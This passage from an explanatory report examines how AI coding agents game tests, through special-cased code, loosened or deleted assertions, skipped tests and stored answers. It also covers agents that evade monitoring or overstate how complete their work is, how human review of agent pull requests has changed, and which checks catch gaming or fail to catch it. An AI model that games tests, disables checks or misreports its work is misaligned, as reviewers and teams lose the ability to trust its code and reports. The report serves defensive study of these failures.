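|---|---|---|---|
| Added at least one | 34.5% | 43.3% | 1.50 to 1.58 |
| Modified at least one | 26.4% | 21.7% | 0.70 to 0.76 |
| Deleted at least one | 4.6% | 3.7% | 0.51 to 0.77 |

Agents therefore mostly add tests and leave the old ones alone. This is evidence against the idea that they routinely tamper with existing tests, at least in code that projects accept. Agent-supported pull requests added an assertion to 23.5% of the tests they modified, compared with 19.6% for human-authored pull requests, an odds ratio of 1.31.

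Milanese and colleagues found no difference in how often the two groups removed or rewrote assertions, but their method can't show whether a rewritten assertion became stricter or looser. It counts a rewritten assertion as one removed and one added, so Version B, which replaced "== 6.50" with "> 5.00", would count as a change that added assertions.

The researchers could detect one extreme kind of weakening, in which a modified test loses all its assertions. This happened in 0.79% of modified tests in agent-supported pull requests and 0.49% in human-authored ones, but most of the cases came from a few projects. They estimated that in a typical project agents did this much less often than people, though in about a fifth of projects agents seemed to do it more. Some of these edits may only have moved the assertions into a shared helper function, but the researchers didn't check for this. They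 conclude that their data don't show whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

### What the merged changes can't show

Agents may leave old tests alone for reasons unrelated to honesty. Milanese and colleagues suggest that adding a test is easier because the agent can work from the change in front of it, but has to work out what an old test was for before editing it. Developers may also give agents tasks that call for new tests. Whatever the reason, old tests that are left alone can go out of date.

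The comparison is also too coarse to detect occasional cheating. Suppose 1% of agent-supported pull requests loosened a test that an honest agent would have left alone. Those cases would account for at most one percentage point of the 21.7% in the table. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between agents and people runs from 2.9 to 6.5 points, which is too wide to reveal an effect of that size.

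Looking only at merged changes misses some of the gaming. Reviewers may have rejected the worst pull requests, and in others a developer may have restored a loosened assertion before the merge. Merged changes are the right sample for a team that wants to know what ends up in its code, but they can't show how often agents try to game the tests. That rate matters if reviewers are about to become less careful.

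The human-authored group probably contains some agents' work, because not every agent leaves a trace. All the projects use Java, and agents may behave differently in other languages. In Python, for example, Dipongkor and colleagues found that existing tests ran far less of the new code.

Special-casing doesn't appear in these results. Version A changes no tests, so Milanese and colleagues would count it as an ordinary code change.

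### Evidence from real sessions

A session transcript can show more than a merged change because it records the failed test, the edit that followed and often the agent's stated reason. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026 by the AI research organisation Transluce, examined about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from a public collection called SWE-chat, and the others from work at Transluce.

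The researchers looked for what they call monitor evasion, where an agent weakens or avoids a check on its own work without the user's permission. Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against detailed written criteria, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every verdict of severe evasion. People spot-checked the results and revised the criteria. Editing a test counts as legitimate if the test was wrong and the new version still distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour, but simply deleting the failed assertion does not.

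Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of 4,990 SWE-chat sessions and 0.0% of 3,671 Transluce sessions. In some cases, the agent reasoned that it shouldn't disable tests and then disabled them anyway. The agent severely overstated how complete or well checked its work was in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own.

The 1.9% includes agents that skipped a required review, switched off the checks that run before a commit, or merged changes without permission, so it is too high as a rate for gamed tests alone. But it also leaves out many cases, because a case counts as severe only if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code reaching the main branch. A quietly loosened assertion in an open pull request would usually not qualify, because somebody still has to review the change. If reviewers defer to the green check, their review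 is a weaker safeguard than the criteria imply.

The difference between the two sets of sessions may be more informative than either rate, because it suggests that a team shouldn't assume somebody else's rate applies to its own work. The people, projects and instructions all differed, and Transluce warns that the models did too, so nobody can say which of these caused the difference. If 1.9% of changes had a problem this serious, a developer who opened 44 pull requests a month, the average at the company that He and colleagues studied, would open about ten pull requests with such a problem a year, but might not open any at the rate in Transluce's own sessions.

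That range is about as close as these two studies come to a real-world rate, but it applies to sessions and combines several kinds of misconduct. To find the rate for gamed code, someone would have to compare a random sample of merged agent changes with the original requests, looking for loosened assertions and special cases. Neither Transluce nor Milanese and colleagues did this. Special-casing is the bigger gap because Transluce's criteria don't list it as an example of monitor evasion either, so both studies could have included many changes like Version A without counting them.

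## Whether people review agent-written pull requests less closely

A gamed change does no harm until somebody merges it, so the damage depends partly on how closely people review agents' pull requests. Public GitHub records show that projects now leave fewer of these pull requests unreviewed, but in the first half of 2025, people who reviewed many of them began to approve more and comment less. The records don't show whether passing CI checks explain either trend.

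### More pull requests get a review

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected more than 2.5 million pull requests for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They came from 2,860 public GitHub projects, each with at least one pull request from an agent and one from a person. The pull requests date from January 2020 to February 2026, but very few from before 2025 are by agents.

In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, while the share for human-written pull requests stayed at about 14%.

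In the median project, the share of pull requests merged without review was close to zero every month, for both agents and people. The high early figure came from a minority of projects. In May 2025, 34% of projects with agent pull requests merged all of them without review, and by February 2026 that had fallen to 13%.

These figures include any review that a person left on GitHub. They don't measure how carefully that person read the code, and they exclude developers who read all the code in another program and merged it without a comment.

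### Whether the developer counts as author or reviewer

Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part in each review. The table gives averages across projects, as shares of merged pull requests.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
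| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

(The 34.5% is higher than the 12% for February 2026 because it includes the early months and gives small projects the same weight as large ones.)

Whether agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's depends on how one classifies the developer who ran the agent. If the agent is the author, that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and someone other than the author reviewed 65.5% of agents' pull requests, compared with 48.0% of people's. If the agent is only a tool, the developer is checking their own work, and the figure for agents' pull requests falls to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both classifications defensible.

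One way around the problem is to count everyone who wrote or looked at a change. Every human-written pull request has at least one such person, its author, and 48.0% have at least two. Among agents' pull requests, 65.5% have at least one person on record, and at most 25.4% have two or more. By this count, agents' code gets less human attention, unless many developers read it without leaving a record.

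The developer who requested the code may be better than a colleague at catching gamed code, because the developer knows the shop's pricing rule and a colleague may not have it open. But the developer also wants the task finished and has just read the agent's report that every test passed.

### Pull requests that change tests

Some kinds of agent-written change get much less review than others. In projects that merge some pull requests without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that nobody reviewed 69% of agents' test pull requests, 41% of their refactorings (changes that reorganise code without altering what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. The share of people's pull requests that went unreviewed was much lower and varied little, from 8% for new features to 14% for changes to CI.

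The 69% is a poor guide to how closely people review weakened assertions. Those are in test files, but the "test" label describes a pull request's main purpose, and many pull requests with other labels also edit tests. Version B would probably count as a new feature because its purpose was to add a shipping function, even though it also loosened two assertions. Many pull requests with the test label presumably just add tests, which is what agents mostly do to test suites. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects decide what to review by how risky it seems, and a new test seems safe to skip.

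The lack of review is more worrying when a developer has asked an agent to get a failing test suite to pass, because the agent then has an obvious reason to loosen an assertion. The resulting pull request may well carry the test label, but nobody has counted how many of the unreviewed 69% were of this kind.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

A project can require a review of every change and still get careless reviews. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of carelessness by following individual reviewers. They used AIDev, a public dataset of agent-written pull requests, and selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of them. These people wrote 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025.

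The researchers put each person's reviews in chronological order and compared the first half with the second. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. (Both rates are low because most GitHub reviews neither approve a change nor formally request revisions.) About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so. The change is larger when the reviews are divided into tenths.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
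|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Formally requested revisions | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The pull requests didn't get smaller over the period, so easier work probably doesn't explain the trend. In the same projects, the approval rate for people's pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. By June, the rate for agents' pull requests was about 10 percentage points higher than for people's.

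Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents deserved more trust, they may have had too much to review, or they may have become habituated, inspecting less after a run of changes that turned out fine. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which the researchers attribute mainly to longer queues. They favour habituation under a growing workload, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The researchers argue that if those reviewers had only come to trust the agents more, they would have kept inspecting the code as closely.

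That argument depends on the number of comments reflecting how closely people review, but reviewers mostly comment when they find something to object to. If the agents' code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers still read every line. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up study of the same reviews, makes habituation look somewhat less likely. It found that the comments people did write were as good late on as early on. They averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last, referred to specific code about as often, and were about as likely to ask a question or request a particular change. The researchers had expected comments to become vaguer as reviewers lost interest. Careful reviewers who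 found fewer faults would write fewer comments of the same quality, but so would reviewers who skimmed most changes and read a few properly.

### Why both trends can hold

Agarwal and colleagues counted how many merged pull requests got a review, while Yu's team measured what happened in each review. Their results can therefore both be true, although Agarwal and colleagues describe theirs as the opposite of the habituation that Yu's team reported. Suppose a project merges 100 agent pull requests in one month, reviews 50 of them and averages one comment per review. Later it reviews 88 out of 100 and averages 0.8 comments. The project now reviews far more of the agents' work, and the total number of comments has risen from 50 to about 70, but the average review has fewer comments than before.

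The two studies also cover largely different months. The AIDev reviews end in July 2025, when the share of agent pull requests without review had only started to fall. Reviewers might have become more careful again afterwards. People who started reviewing agents' work later could also account for much of the increase in the share reviewed, since Yu's team followed only repeat reviewers.

One trend may have helped cause the other. Besides counting reviews, Agarwal's team analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads for developers' explanations of how agents have changed review. These explanations most often started with the volume of code, which developers said leads people to skim. If that is right, a project that reviews every agent pull request without adding reviewers will get shallower reviews. The researchers present this as a theory for others to test, based on developers'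 online claims.

Review coverage rose in the public projects in Agarwal's sample, but at the company studied by He and colleagues, the share of pull requests with any human review fell as output doubled. The public projects may have been recovering from a period of unusually careless merging that the company never had.

### What a fast merge shows

Projects often merge agents' pull requests quickly, which can look like evidence that nobody reads them. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests from the AIDev dataset, all in projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). Projects merged 71.5%, closed 21.6% without merging and had not decided on the other 6.9%. For OpenAI's Codex, the median time to a decision was less than an hour.

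*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) starts from the same dataset but reports quite different merge rates for some agents.

| Agent | Merged (Nachuma and Zibran) | Median time to a decision | Merged (Mazloomzadeh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | under 1 hour | 90.0% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 9 hours | 37.8% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 13 hours | 69.4% |

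Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked only at Python projects, used data up to November 2025 and left out pull requests that were still open, of which Copilot had many. Those choices were enough to reverse the ranking of Devin and Copilot by merge rate, so merge rate alone is a poor guide to how strict reviewers are.

How quickly a pull request is merged is no better a guide to how closely people reviewed it. Some changes are so small that an hour is plenty of time to read them, and Nachuma and Zibran found that smaller changes were more likely to be merged. They also found that having at least one review was the strongest predictor of merging. But in many projects an approving review is part of the merge procedure, so this finding doesn't show that people read the changes before merging them.

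A short delay may also mean that a developer merged their own agent's work. In the average project in Agarwal's sample, about three-quarters of the merged agent pull requests had no reviewer other than the developer who ran the agent. For these, the time to merge doesn't show how much of the code the developer read. They may have read the whole diff in the agent's own window before the pull request was opened, or they may not have read it at all.

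*How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign of self-merging. It compared 324 agent pull requests meant to make programs faster with 83 from people. Projects merged 57% of the agents' pull requests and 65% of the people's. The median merge took 0.03 hours (less than two minutes) for agents and 2.65 hours for people. A developer could hardly have asked a colleague to review the code in under two minutes. If the project's CI takes longer than that, the developer also merged before it finished.

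Some of those merges were probably careless. Only 45.7% of the agents' pull requests gave any evidence that the change made the program faster, compared with 63.6% of those written by people. However, Peng and colleagues had to take the people's pull requests from more popular projects, with at least 500 stars, which may have had stricter standards.

Merge times for agents' pull requests, like the share without review, have been moving towards the human figure. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median for agents rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours in early 2026, while the median for people rose from about five hours to eight. This makes it unlikely that reviewers are increasingly approving agents' work on sight, though longer queues could produce the same numbers.

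If agents' code were being merged because people had stopped checking it, it would probably cause more bugs than people's code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people and found that the agents' were no more likely to introduce bugs, and on some comparisons less likely. This is mildly reassuring, but bug counts, like revert counts, leave out faults nobody has noticed.

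### What reviewers say about a green check

None of these records shows what a reviewer was thinking. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests. They told respondents to assume that CI had passed and asked how likely they would be to accept each of eight types of change without further explanation, first if a person had written it and then if an AI had. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for six of the eight.

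| Type of change, with CI passing | Written by a person | Written by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Respondents gave AI-written code lower ratings for all eight types. The largest drop was for refactoring. The author of a refactoring claims that the program behaves as it did before, but a test suite can confirm this only for the behaviour it checks. Very few respondents would accept a green check as sufficient for complex features, whoever wrote the code. They were much more willing to accept one for new tests, the category in which agents' pull requests most often go unreviewed.

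*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same survey, reports that 61.1% of respondents said they require more evidence before approving AI-written code. When asked what most often convinces them, 55.2% chose their own reasoning through critical cases, nearly double the 28.5% who chose it for people's code, and fewer relied on test coverage.

If reviewers behave as they say they do, few defer to the green check on agents' code. But the pilots who reacted to a false fire message also described a more careful standard than the one they had followed. The survey recruited some respondents from reviewers in AIDev, the dataset in which approvals of agents' pull requests had overtaken approvals of people's by June 2025. The respondents may not be the same people whose approvals rose, and their views may have changed since. Still, the contrast is a reason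 not to assume that reviewers are as careful when busy as they say they are.

The survey's design may also have exaggerated respondents' caution. The question about AI-written code always came second and mentioned additional human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the differences as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship. People who answer a long survey about reviewing AI-written code probably also care more than most about such reviews.

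The survey also asked what reviewers require before they start on an AI-authored pull request, and 66.5% chose passing CI or tests, more than chose anything else. Most of these reviewers therefore see the result before they read the code, which is a premise of the argument about deference. This also makes the effect of the result hard to study from existing records, because reviewers seldom read agents' code closely while a check is failing, and when they do, that code is likely to be worse in other ways.

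### Experiments on what reviewers know

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), participants who knew that a language model had written the code searched it harder than participants who didn't know, and they were better at checking and repairing it. This suggests that clearly labeling agents' code would be a simple remedy.

But the experiment had only 28 participants, and a much larger one found no such benefit. Rahman and colleagues describe a study in which Singh and others showed 385 developers a proposed code revision labeled as written by either a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect on which revisions the developers accepted. They accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, which fits the idea that people check less when checking is hard.

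According to GitHub's guide to reviewing agents' pull requests, *More Code, Less Reuse* (January 2026) found that agents' code repeated existing code more often than people's did and left more work for later, yet reviewers felt better about approving it. The guide suggests this is because the code looks clean. This supports the suspicion that tidy code makes reviewers less careful, but a reviewer can feel good about a change and still read it carefully.

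None of these studies varied the test result that reviewers saw. Everyone in the surveys had to assume that CI had passed, the experiments varied the author's name or the code, and the GitHub records can't separate the effect of a passing check from that of the better code that usually passes. The central step in the argument, that a green check makes people inspect agents' code less, therefore still depends on flight-simulator studies and inference.

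### An experiment that would test the effect

A direct test would give experienced reviewers the same set of agent-written pull requests and randomly vary only what they see about CI. Some pull requests would show a green check, and the others would show a notice that the results will appear after the reviewer submits a verdict. All the pull requests would have passed CI, so the researchers wouldn't have to deceive the reviewers.

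A few of the changes would contain faults that the tests miss, such as a special case like Version A, a pair of loosened assertions like Version B, and an ordinary mistake like rounding up a parcel's weight. The rest should be sound, because if every second change had a fault, reviewers would soon look more closely than they do at work.

Researchers can measure how closely people review code by how many of its faults they find, how long they spend in the test files, and whether they try an input that no test covers. These measures are better than approval rates, because even a perfectly careful reviewer should approve more often after seeing a green check.

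If reviewers defer to the CI check, they should find fewer of the planted faults when it is visible than when it is hidden. If they instead use it to divide the work sensibly, spending less time on what the tests cover and more on everything else, they should find at least as many.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If people found 60% of the faults without the green check and 50% with it, the researchers would need nearly 400 reviews of faulty code under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person reviewed two faulty changes, they would need about 390 reviewers, roughly as many as Singh and others recruited. To learn whether the check affects reviews of agents' code more than reviews of people's code, the researchers would also have to vary the author's name. Detecting a ten-percentage-point difference between those two effects would take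 about four times as many reviews.

A large company could run a cheaper version of this experiment during ordinary work by hiding CI results from a random half of its reviewers until they submit their first comments. Required checks would still block failing code, so the company would take little extra risk. Without planted faults to count, it would have to compare the problems each group raised and the bugs that turned up later. Reviewers used to waiting for CI might also assume that a hidden result was a pass, which would make any effect of the green check look smaller than it is.

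## Which checks reveal special-cased code and weakened assertions

A team can make gamed code harder to merge by adding checks such as hidden tests, AI reviewers, and a script that flags edited tests. None of them catches everything, and several also stop honest changes.

### What gaming looks like in a diff

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) lists seven suspicious behaviours that the team looked for while training coding agents. Three of these can leave evidence in a diff: fitting code to the visible tests, changing the tests or their expected results, and changing the tools that run the tests. The table below splits these three into more specific forms and adds replaced dependencies, where a stand-in takes the place of an outside service or another part of the program.

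| Form | What a reviewer sees | An honest reason for similar lines |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Constants in the program that match the tests' expected results | The business really does use a price table |
| Branches on test data | A condition that mentions a name, file or input found only in the tests | The input is a real special case |
| Loosened assertions | A range, a type check or "not empty" in place of an exact value | The result varies from run to run |
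| Deleted tests or assertions | Removed lines with nothing in their place | The feature no longer exists |
| Skipped tests | A marker for skipping or expected failure, or a renamed test | The feature doesn't work on that platform |
| Regenerated expected output | A rewritten data file next to the changed code | The output was supposed to change |
| Replaced dependencies | A stand-in that always returns success | The real service would charge a card |
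| Altered CI commands | Ignored failures, a lower coverage threshold, longer time limits | A slower machine needs more time |

The other four behaviours, such as looking up a published fix, usually show only in the record of the agent's session.

A reviewer may find the changed lines and still be unable to tell whether they are correct. Suppose the shop saves its thirty prices in a file, and a test compares the function's output with that file. Developers usually have a command that rewrites the file from the program's current output. If the agent runs it on Version B, the command replaces all 28 prices from 3 kg to 30 kg with wrong ones, and the test passes. The reviewer would see the same 28 lines change after a real price increase.

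Special-casing can be even harder to recognise. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent working on Carbon, a PHP library for dates. The agent saw that the visible tests used the default conversion factors, so it added a branch that checked for those defaults. The agent's notes show that it wrote the branch because of the tests, but in a diff the branch would look like an ordinary check for custom settings.

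An automated review of one Qwen model's training runs flagged code fitted to visible tests in 30% of them, changes to the test tools in 8%, and changes to tests or expected results in 4%. Some of the flagged behaviour may be innocent. In one published example, an agent working on the browser qutebrowser planned to skip tests on toolkit versions where the tested feature doesn't work. *The Verification Horizon* notes that reviewers have to distinguish gaming from legitimate skips like this.

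GitHub advises reviewers to check CI and test settings before any application code. They should look for removed, skipped or renamed tests, lower coverage thresholds, new conditions on CI steps, and workflows that no longer run on pull requests. Pytest finds tests by their names, so renaming "test_ten_kg" to "check_ten_kg" silently removes it from the run.

A script can do most of this in seconds, but it will raise many false alarms. Milanese and colleagues estimated that, in a typical Java project, about 22% of agent-supported pull requests that changed both code and tests modified an existing test. If 1% of those pull requests loosened a test dishonestly, a rule that flagged every modified test would raise about 21 false alarms for each real case. Reviewers may soon start approving flagged changes by habit.

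### The checks applied to the shipping function

Both faulty versions have 100% line coverage, so a coverage rule exposes neither. GitHub also tells reviewers to require a new test that fails on the old code. This rule works well for bug fixes because it excludes tests that pass whatever the program does. But the shop had no shipping function before, so every assertion would fail on the old code, including the two that Version B loosened.

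If CI runs its own locked copy of the tests, Version B fails and Version A still passes.

Mutation testing examines the tests instead of the program. A tool introduces one small fault into the code, called a mutant, and runs the test suite. The suite catches the fault if any test fails, but if every test passes, it can't distinguish the faulty program from the original. The tool then restores the code and tries another fault. The mutation score is the share of faults that the suite catches.

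In Version B, the tool might change the rate from $1.00 to $2.00. The function then returns 7.00 at 3 kg and 21.00 at 10 kg. Both are more than 5.00, so the tests still pass, and the tool reports the change as undetected. The reviewer then knows where to look, though the result doesn't prove that the rate is wrong.

In Version A, the tool can change a stored price, the weight next to it or the default of 5.00, and each change makes one of the three tests fail, so Version A gets a perfect score. A function that actually calculates the price could score lower, because the same tests would still pass if the tool removed the step that rounds weights down to a whole kilogram.

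A held-out test at 5 kg, which expects 9.50, exposes both versions. The table also shows how each check turns out on an honest change, in which the shop raises its rate to $2.00 and the developer updates two assertions to match.

| Check | Exposes Version A? | Exposes Version B? | Stops the honest price rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | No | No | No |
| Tests must fail on the old code | No | No | No |
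| Alarm on any edited test | No | Yes | Yes |
| Locked copy of the tests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mutation testing | No | Yes | No |
| Held-out test at 5 kg | Yes | Yes | Yes, until someone changes 9.50 to 11.00 |
| Held-out test at 2 kg | No | No | No |

The last row shows why the choice of held-out test matters. A 2 kg parcel costs $5.00 under the rule, and both faulty versions return that price. A weight picked at random from the 27 that the shop's visible tests don't use would expose either version 26 times out of 27. But if four out of five parcels weighed 2 kg or less, a weight taken from a recent order would expose them at most one time in five.

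### Mutation testing on agents' tests

Mutation testing shows whether a test that runs a line would fail if the line were wrong, which coverage can't show. *MuMuTestUp* (2026), which describes a system for updating tests, separates undetected faults by whether any test runs the faulty line. If none does, the tests need more coverage, and if one does, they need stronger assertions.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) gives an example from paperless-ngx, a program for managing documents. GPT-5.4 wrote a test for a function that processes email, using only messages the function had already seen. The test checked that the result was 0 and that two other counts were as expected. When the researchers replaced the whole function with a single line that returns 0, the test still passed.

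Several benchmarks report mutation scores. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) tested 1,962 faults in code that agents had changed. *LoLBench* (2026) measured the mutation score of its own tests for long tasks in large software systems. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) asked agents to write whole test suites from specifications.

| Tests | Share of faults caught |
|---|---|
| Agents' own tests (*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*) | 68.1% |
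| Held-out tests for the same tasks | 77.1% |
| *LoLBench*, original tests | 61.1% |
| *LoLBench*, after agents added tests aimed at the missed faults | 96.0% |
| Most agents' suites in *TestSuiteBench* | 38% to 56% |

Ordinary test suites miss many faults, so a missed fault is poor evidence of cheating. Most agents' suites in *TestSuiteBench* were 88% to 96% valid, meaning their tests were mostly correct, but they missed many violations of the specification. A team would do better to check whether the score drops when a pull request edits existing tests.

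The improvement in *LoLBench* depended on a correct reference solution, which most teams don't have. The agents wrote tests that passed on that solution and failed on the faulty copies, and each new test had to check an outcome stated in the written proposal. If the shop told its agent only to raise the mutation score of Version B, the agent could change "more than 5.00" to "equals 6.00". The suite would then catch any change to the rate, but it would also require the wrong price. To avoid this, someone has to take the expected price from the pricing rule. The test then requires 6.50, and Version B fails.

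Mutation testing is slow because the tool reruns the tests for each deliberate fault. A five-minute suite takes more than three hours to test 40 faults one after another. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends the method especially when one agent writes both the code and the tests, but warns that it is likely to be the slowest part of a thorough test process. Testing several faults at once requires separate copies of the code so that the faults don't interfere with each other.

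Some faults the tool inserts also don't change what the code returns, so no test can catch them. Suppose a correctly written function returns $5.00 for parcels of at most 2 kg and, for heavier parcels, adds $1.50 for each whole kilogram above 2 kg. If the tool changes "at most 2 kg" to "less than 2 kg", a 2 kg parcel goes to the formula for heavier parcels, which adds nothing and also returns $5.00. Someone may waste time trying to write a test that catches the change.

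Mutation testing can also miss weak assertions about replaced dependencies. A test of the checkout page might use a stand-in for the payment service and assert that the page called it exactly once. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) notes that general mutation tools don't specifically target such calls, so a good mutation score is weak evidence that these assertions are sound.

Counting weak assertions takes less work than mutation testing but provides less information. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) classed an assertion as weak if it checked only that something existed, had a certain type or met a yes-or-no condition. These made up 14.6% of agents' assertions, only a somewhat higher share than in tests written by people. The study sorted assertions by command name and counted the plain "assert" used with pytest as unknown, so it would not have recognised Version B's assertions as weak.

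### Locked and restored tests

Making the tests read-only adds almost no overhead and blocks a very common form of gaming. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small model, attempt hundreds of programming-contest problems many times each. It could edit the tests on some problems and only read them on others. An AI judge labelled the shortcuts, and a human audit confirmed 97% of a sample of the labels. In the data set aside for evaluation, 98.2% of the shortcuts on problems with editable tests involved changing the tests.

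Making the tests read-only didn't stop the model from cheating in other ways. In the evaluation data, at least 84 of the 125 problems with read-only tests had attempts with shortcuts, which could include stored answers and code that recognised the tested inputs. Across the full dataset, 150 attempts with read-only tests took a shortcut and still passed a separate hidden suite of 12 cases per problem, so combining read-only and hidden tests still misses some shortcuts.

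The main drawback of locked tests is that they block honest changes to requirements. A more flexible option is to let the agent edit the tests, then restore the originals and run those too. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) used a similar method to detect cheating on impossible tasks. It ran the restored tests on each agent's final code. If the code passed a test that contradicted the specification, the pass was counted as special-casing.

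An ordinary project could run both the old and new tests in CI and ask the developer to explain every old test that now fails. After a real price rise, the developer could point to the new rate, but for Version B, nothing in the request would explain the failure. This check still takes someone's time, and a hurried reviewer could accept a poor explanation.

### Held-out tests in EvilGenie

Held-out tests were the only check that exposed both versions in the shipping example, but they were much less useful than an AI judge in an experiment designed to compare detection methods. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, a file of test cases and a script that ran them, and could edit everything in it. The researchers had held out a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem.

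The main comparison covered Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To detect gaming, the researchers used the held-out tests, an alarm for edited or deleted test files, and AI judges that read the problem and the final program. A person then reviewed the flagged cases.

The alarm on test files did badly. Every program it flagged was correct. Only Gemini triggered it, mostly by deleting the test script after its program had passed, apparently to clean up, and once by editing the script.

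The held-out tests did better. Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests and failed a held-out one.

| What the program turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking, such as stored answers | 7 |
| A heuristic, meaning a partial method that suits many of the tests | 3 |
| An honest solution that ran too slowly | 3 |
| An honest solution that missed an edge case | 1 |

The alarm was therefore correct for ten of the 14 programs, counting heuristics. The other four were honest attempts that were wrong or too slow, so a team deciding whether to merge would want to know about them too.

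As a judge, GPT-5 missed no known reward hacking by Codex or Claude on the 145 problems with sound tests, and it raised one false alarm. The other nine problems had tests that were wrong or rejected valid answers, and most of GPT-5's mistakes on them were debatable. Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added very little to the judge.

That conclusion is right for researchers who want to count every attempt at cheating, but it undersells held-out tests for a team that merges code. Some programs with stored answers failed even the visible tests. The judge gets credit for finding them, but CI would have blocked them anyway. On the problems with sound tests, only two programs with stored answers passed the visible tests, and both failed a held-out one. (Two is a very small number.)

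The held-out tests were worse at catching heuristics. Claude wrote six heuristic programs that passed the visible tests on those 145 problems, and three of them also passed the held-out tests. Heuristics often compute the answer properly for small inputs and return a fixed answer for large ones, which succeeds if the fixed answer is usually right. Version A's default of 5.00 would also usually be right for a shop that mostly sends light parcels.

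### Why the results differ from those on long tasks

In SpecBench, by contrast, held-out tests revealed gaps averaging more than 40 percentage points for Claude Code. The main reason is probably how the researchers chose the tests. Gabor and colleagues drew their held-out tests at random from the same cases as the visible ones, so a program that passed one set tended to pass the other. Zhao and colleagues wrote held-out tests that combined features the visible tests checked one at a time, which covered behavior the visible tests did not.

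Longer programs are also harder to judge. A contest solution usually fits in one short file, so a judge can compare all of it with the problem. SpecBench's programs are far longer, and a fault may depend on two functions in different files. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on large codebases, and cite *ImpossibleBench*, where AI monitors caught a much smaller share of the cheating on SWE-bench than on LiveCodeBench.

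The two experiments also measured different things. *EvilGenie*'s judge classified each program as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. Most of SpecBench's gap came from honest but incomplete work, which a good judge should call legitimate. *EvilGenie*'s judge could also approve Version B's function, because it isn't shown the edited tests and a rate of $1.00 could be a simple mistake. Held-out tests that combine features or try unusual inputs are therefore better for a team that wants to know whether the code works, whatever the agent's motive.

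### Held-out tests that leak

Held-out tests stop being held out if the agent sees their results. Suppose CI reports that the function returned 5.00 at 5 kg instead of 9.50. The agent can then pass by adding a third entry to Version A's table. The shop now has four visible tests and no hidden ones, and the price at 6 kg is still wrong.

Reporting only whether hidden tests pass or fail slows the leak of information about them but may not stop it. In Microsoft's data-table experiment, agents saw only test names and whether each test passed, and they still built what the tests measured. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward keeps working as a model improves, because training rewards the model for exploiting any difference between the measure and what people wanted. That argument is about training, and nobody has shown how quickly a hidden suite becomes unreliable when a team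 uses it to accept pull requests.

A developer can reduce the leak by telling the agent which requirement it violated without revealing the input. A message such as "The price must rise with every additional kilogram" helps an agent that is trying to fix the pricing rule more than one that stores answers. The team can also add a new hidden case whenever it reveals an old one. Both take work, since a person has to calculate each expected price and update the hidden tests when the requirements change. This takes minutes for the shop but could be a large part of the project for a compiler or a database.

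### AI judges on harder cases

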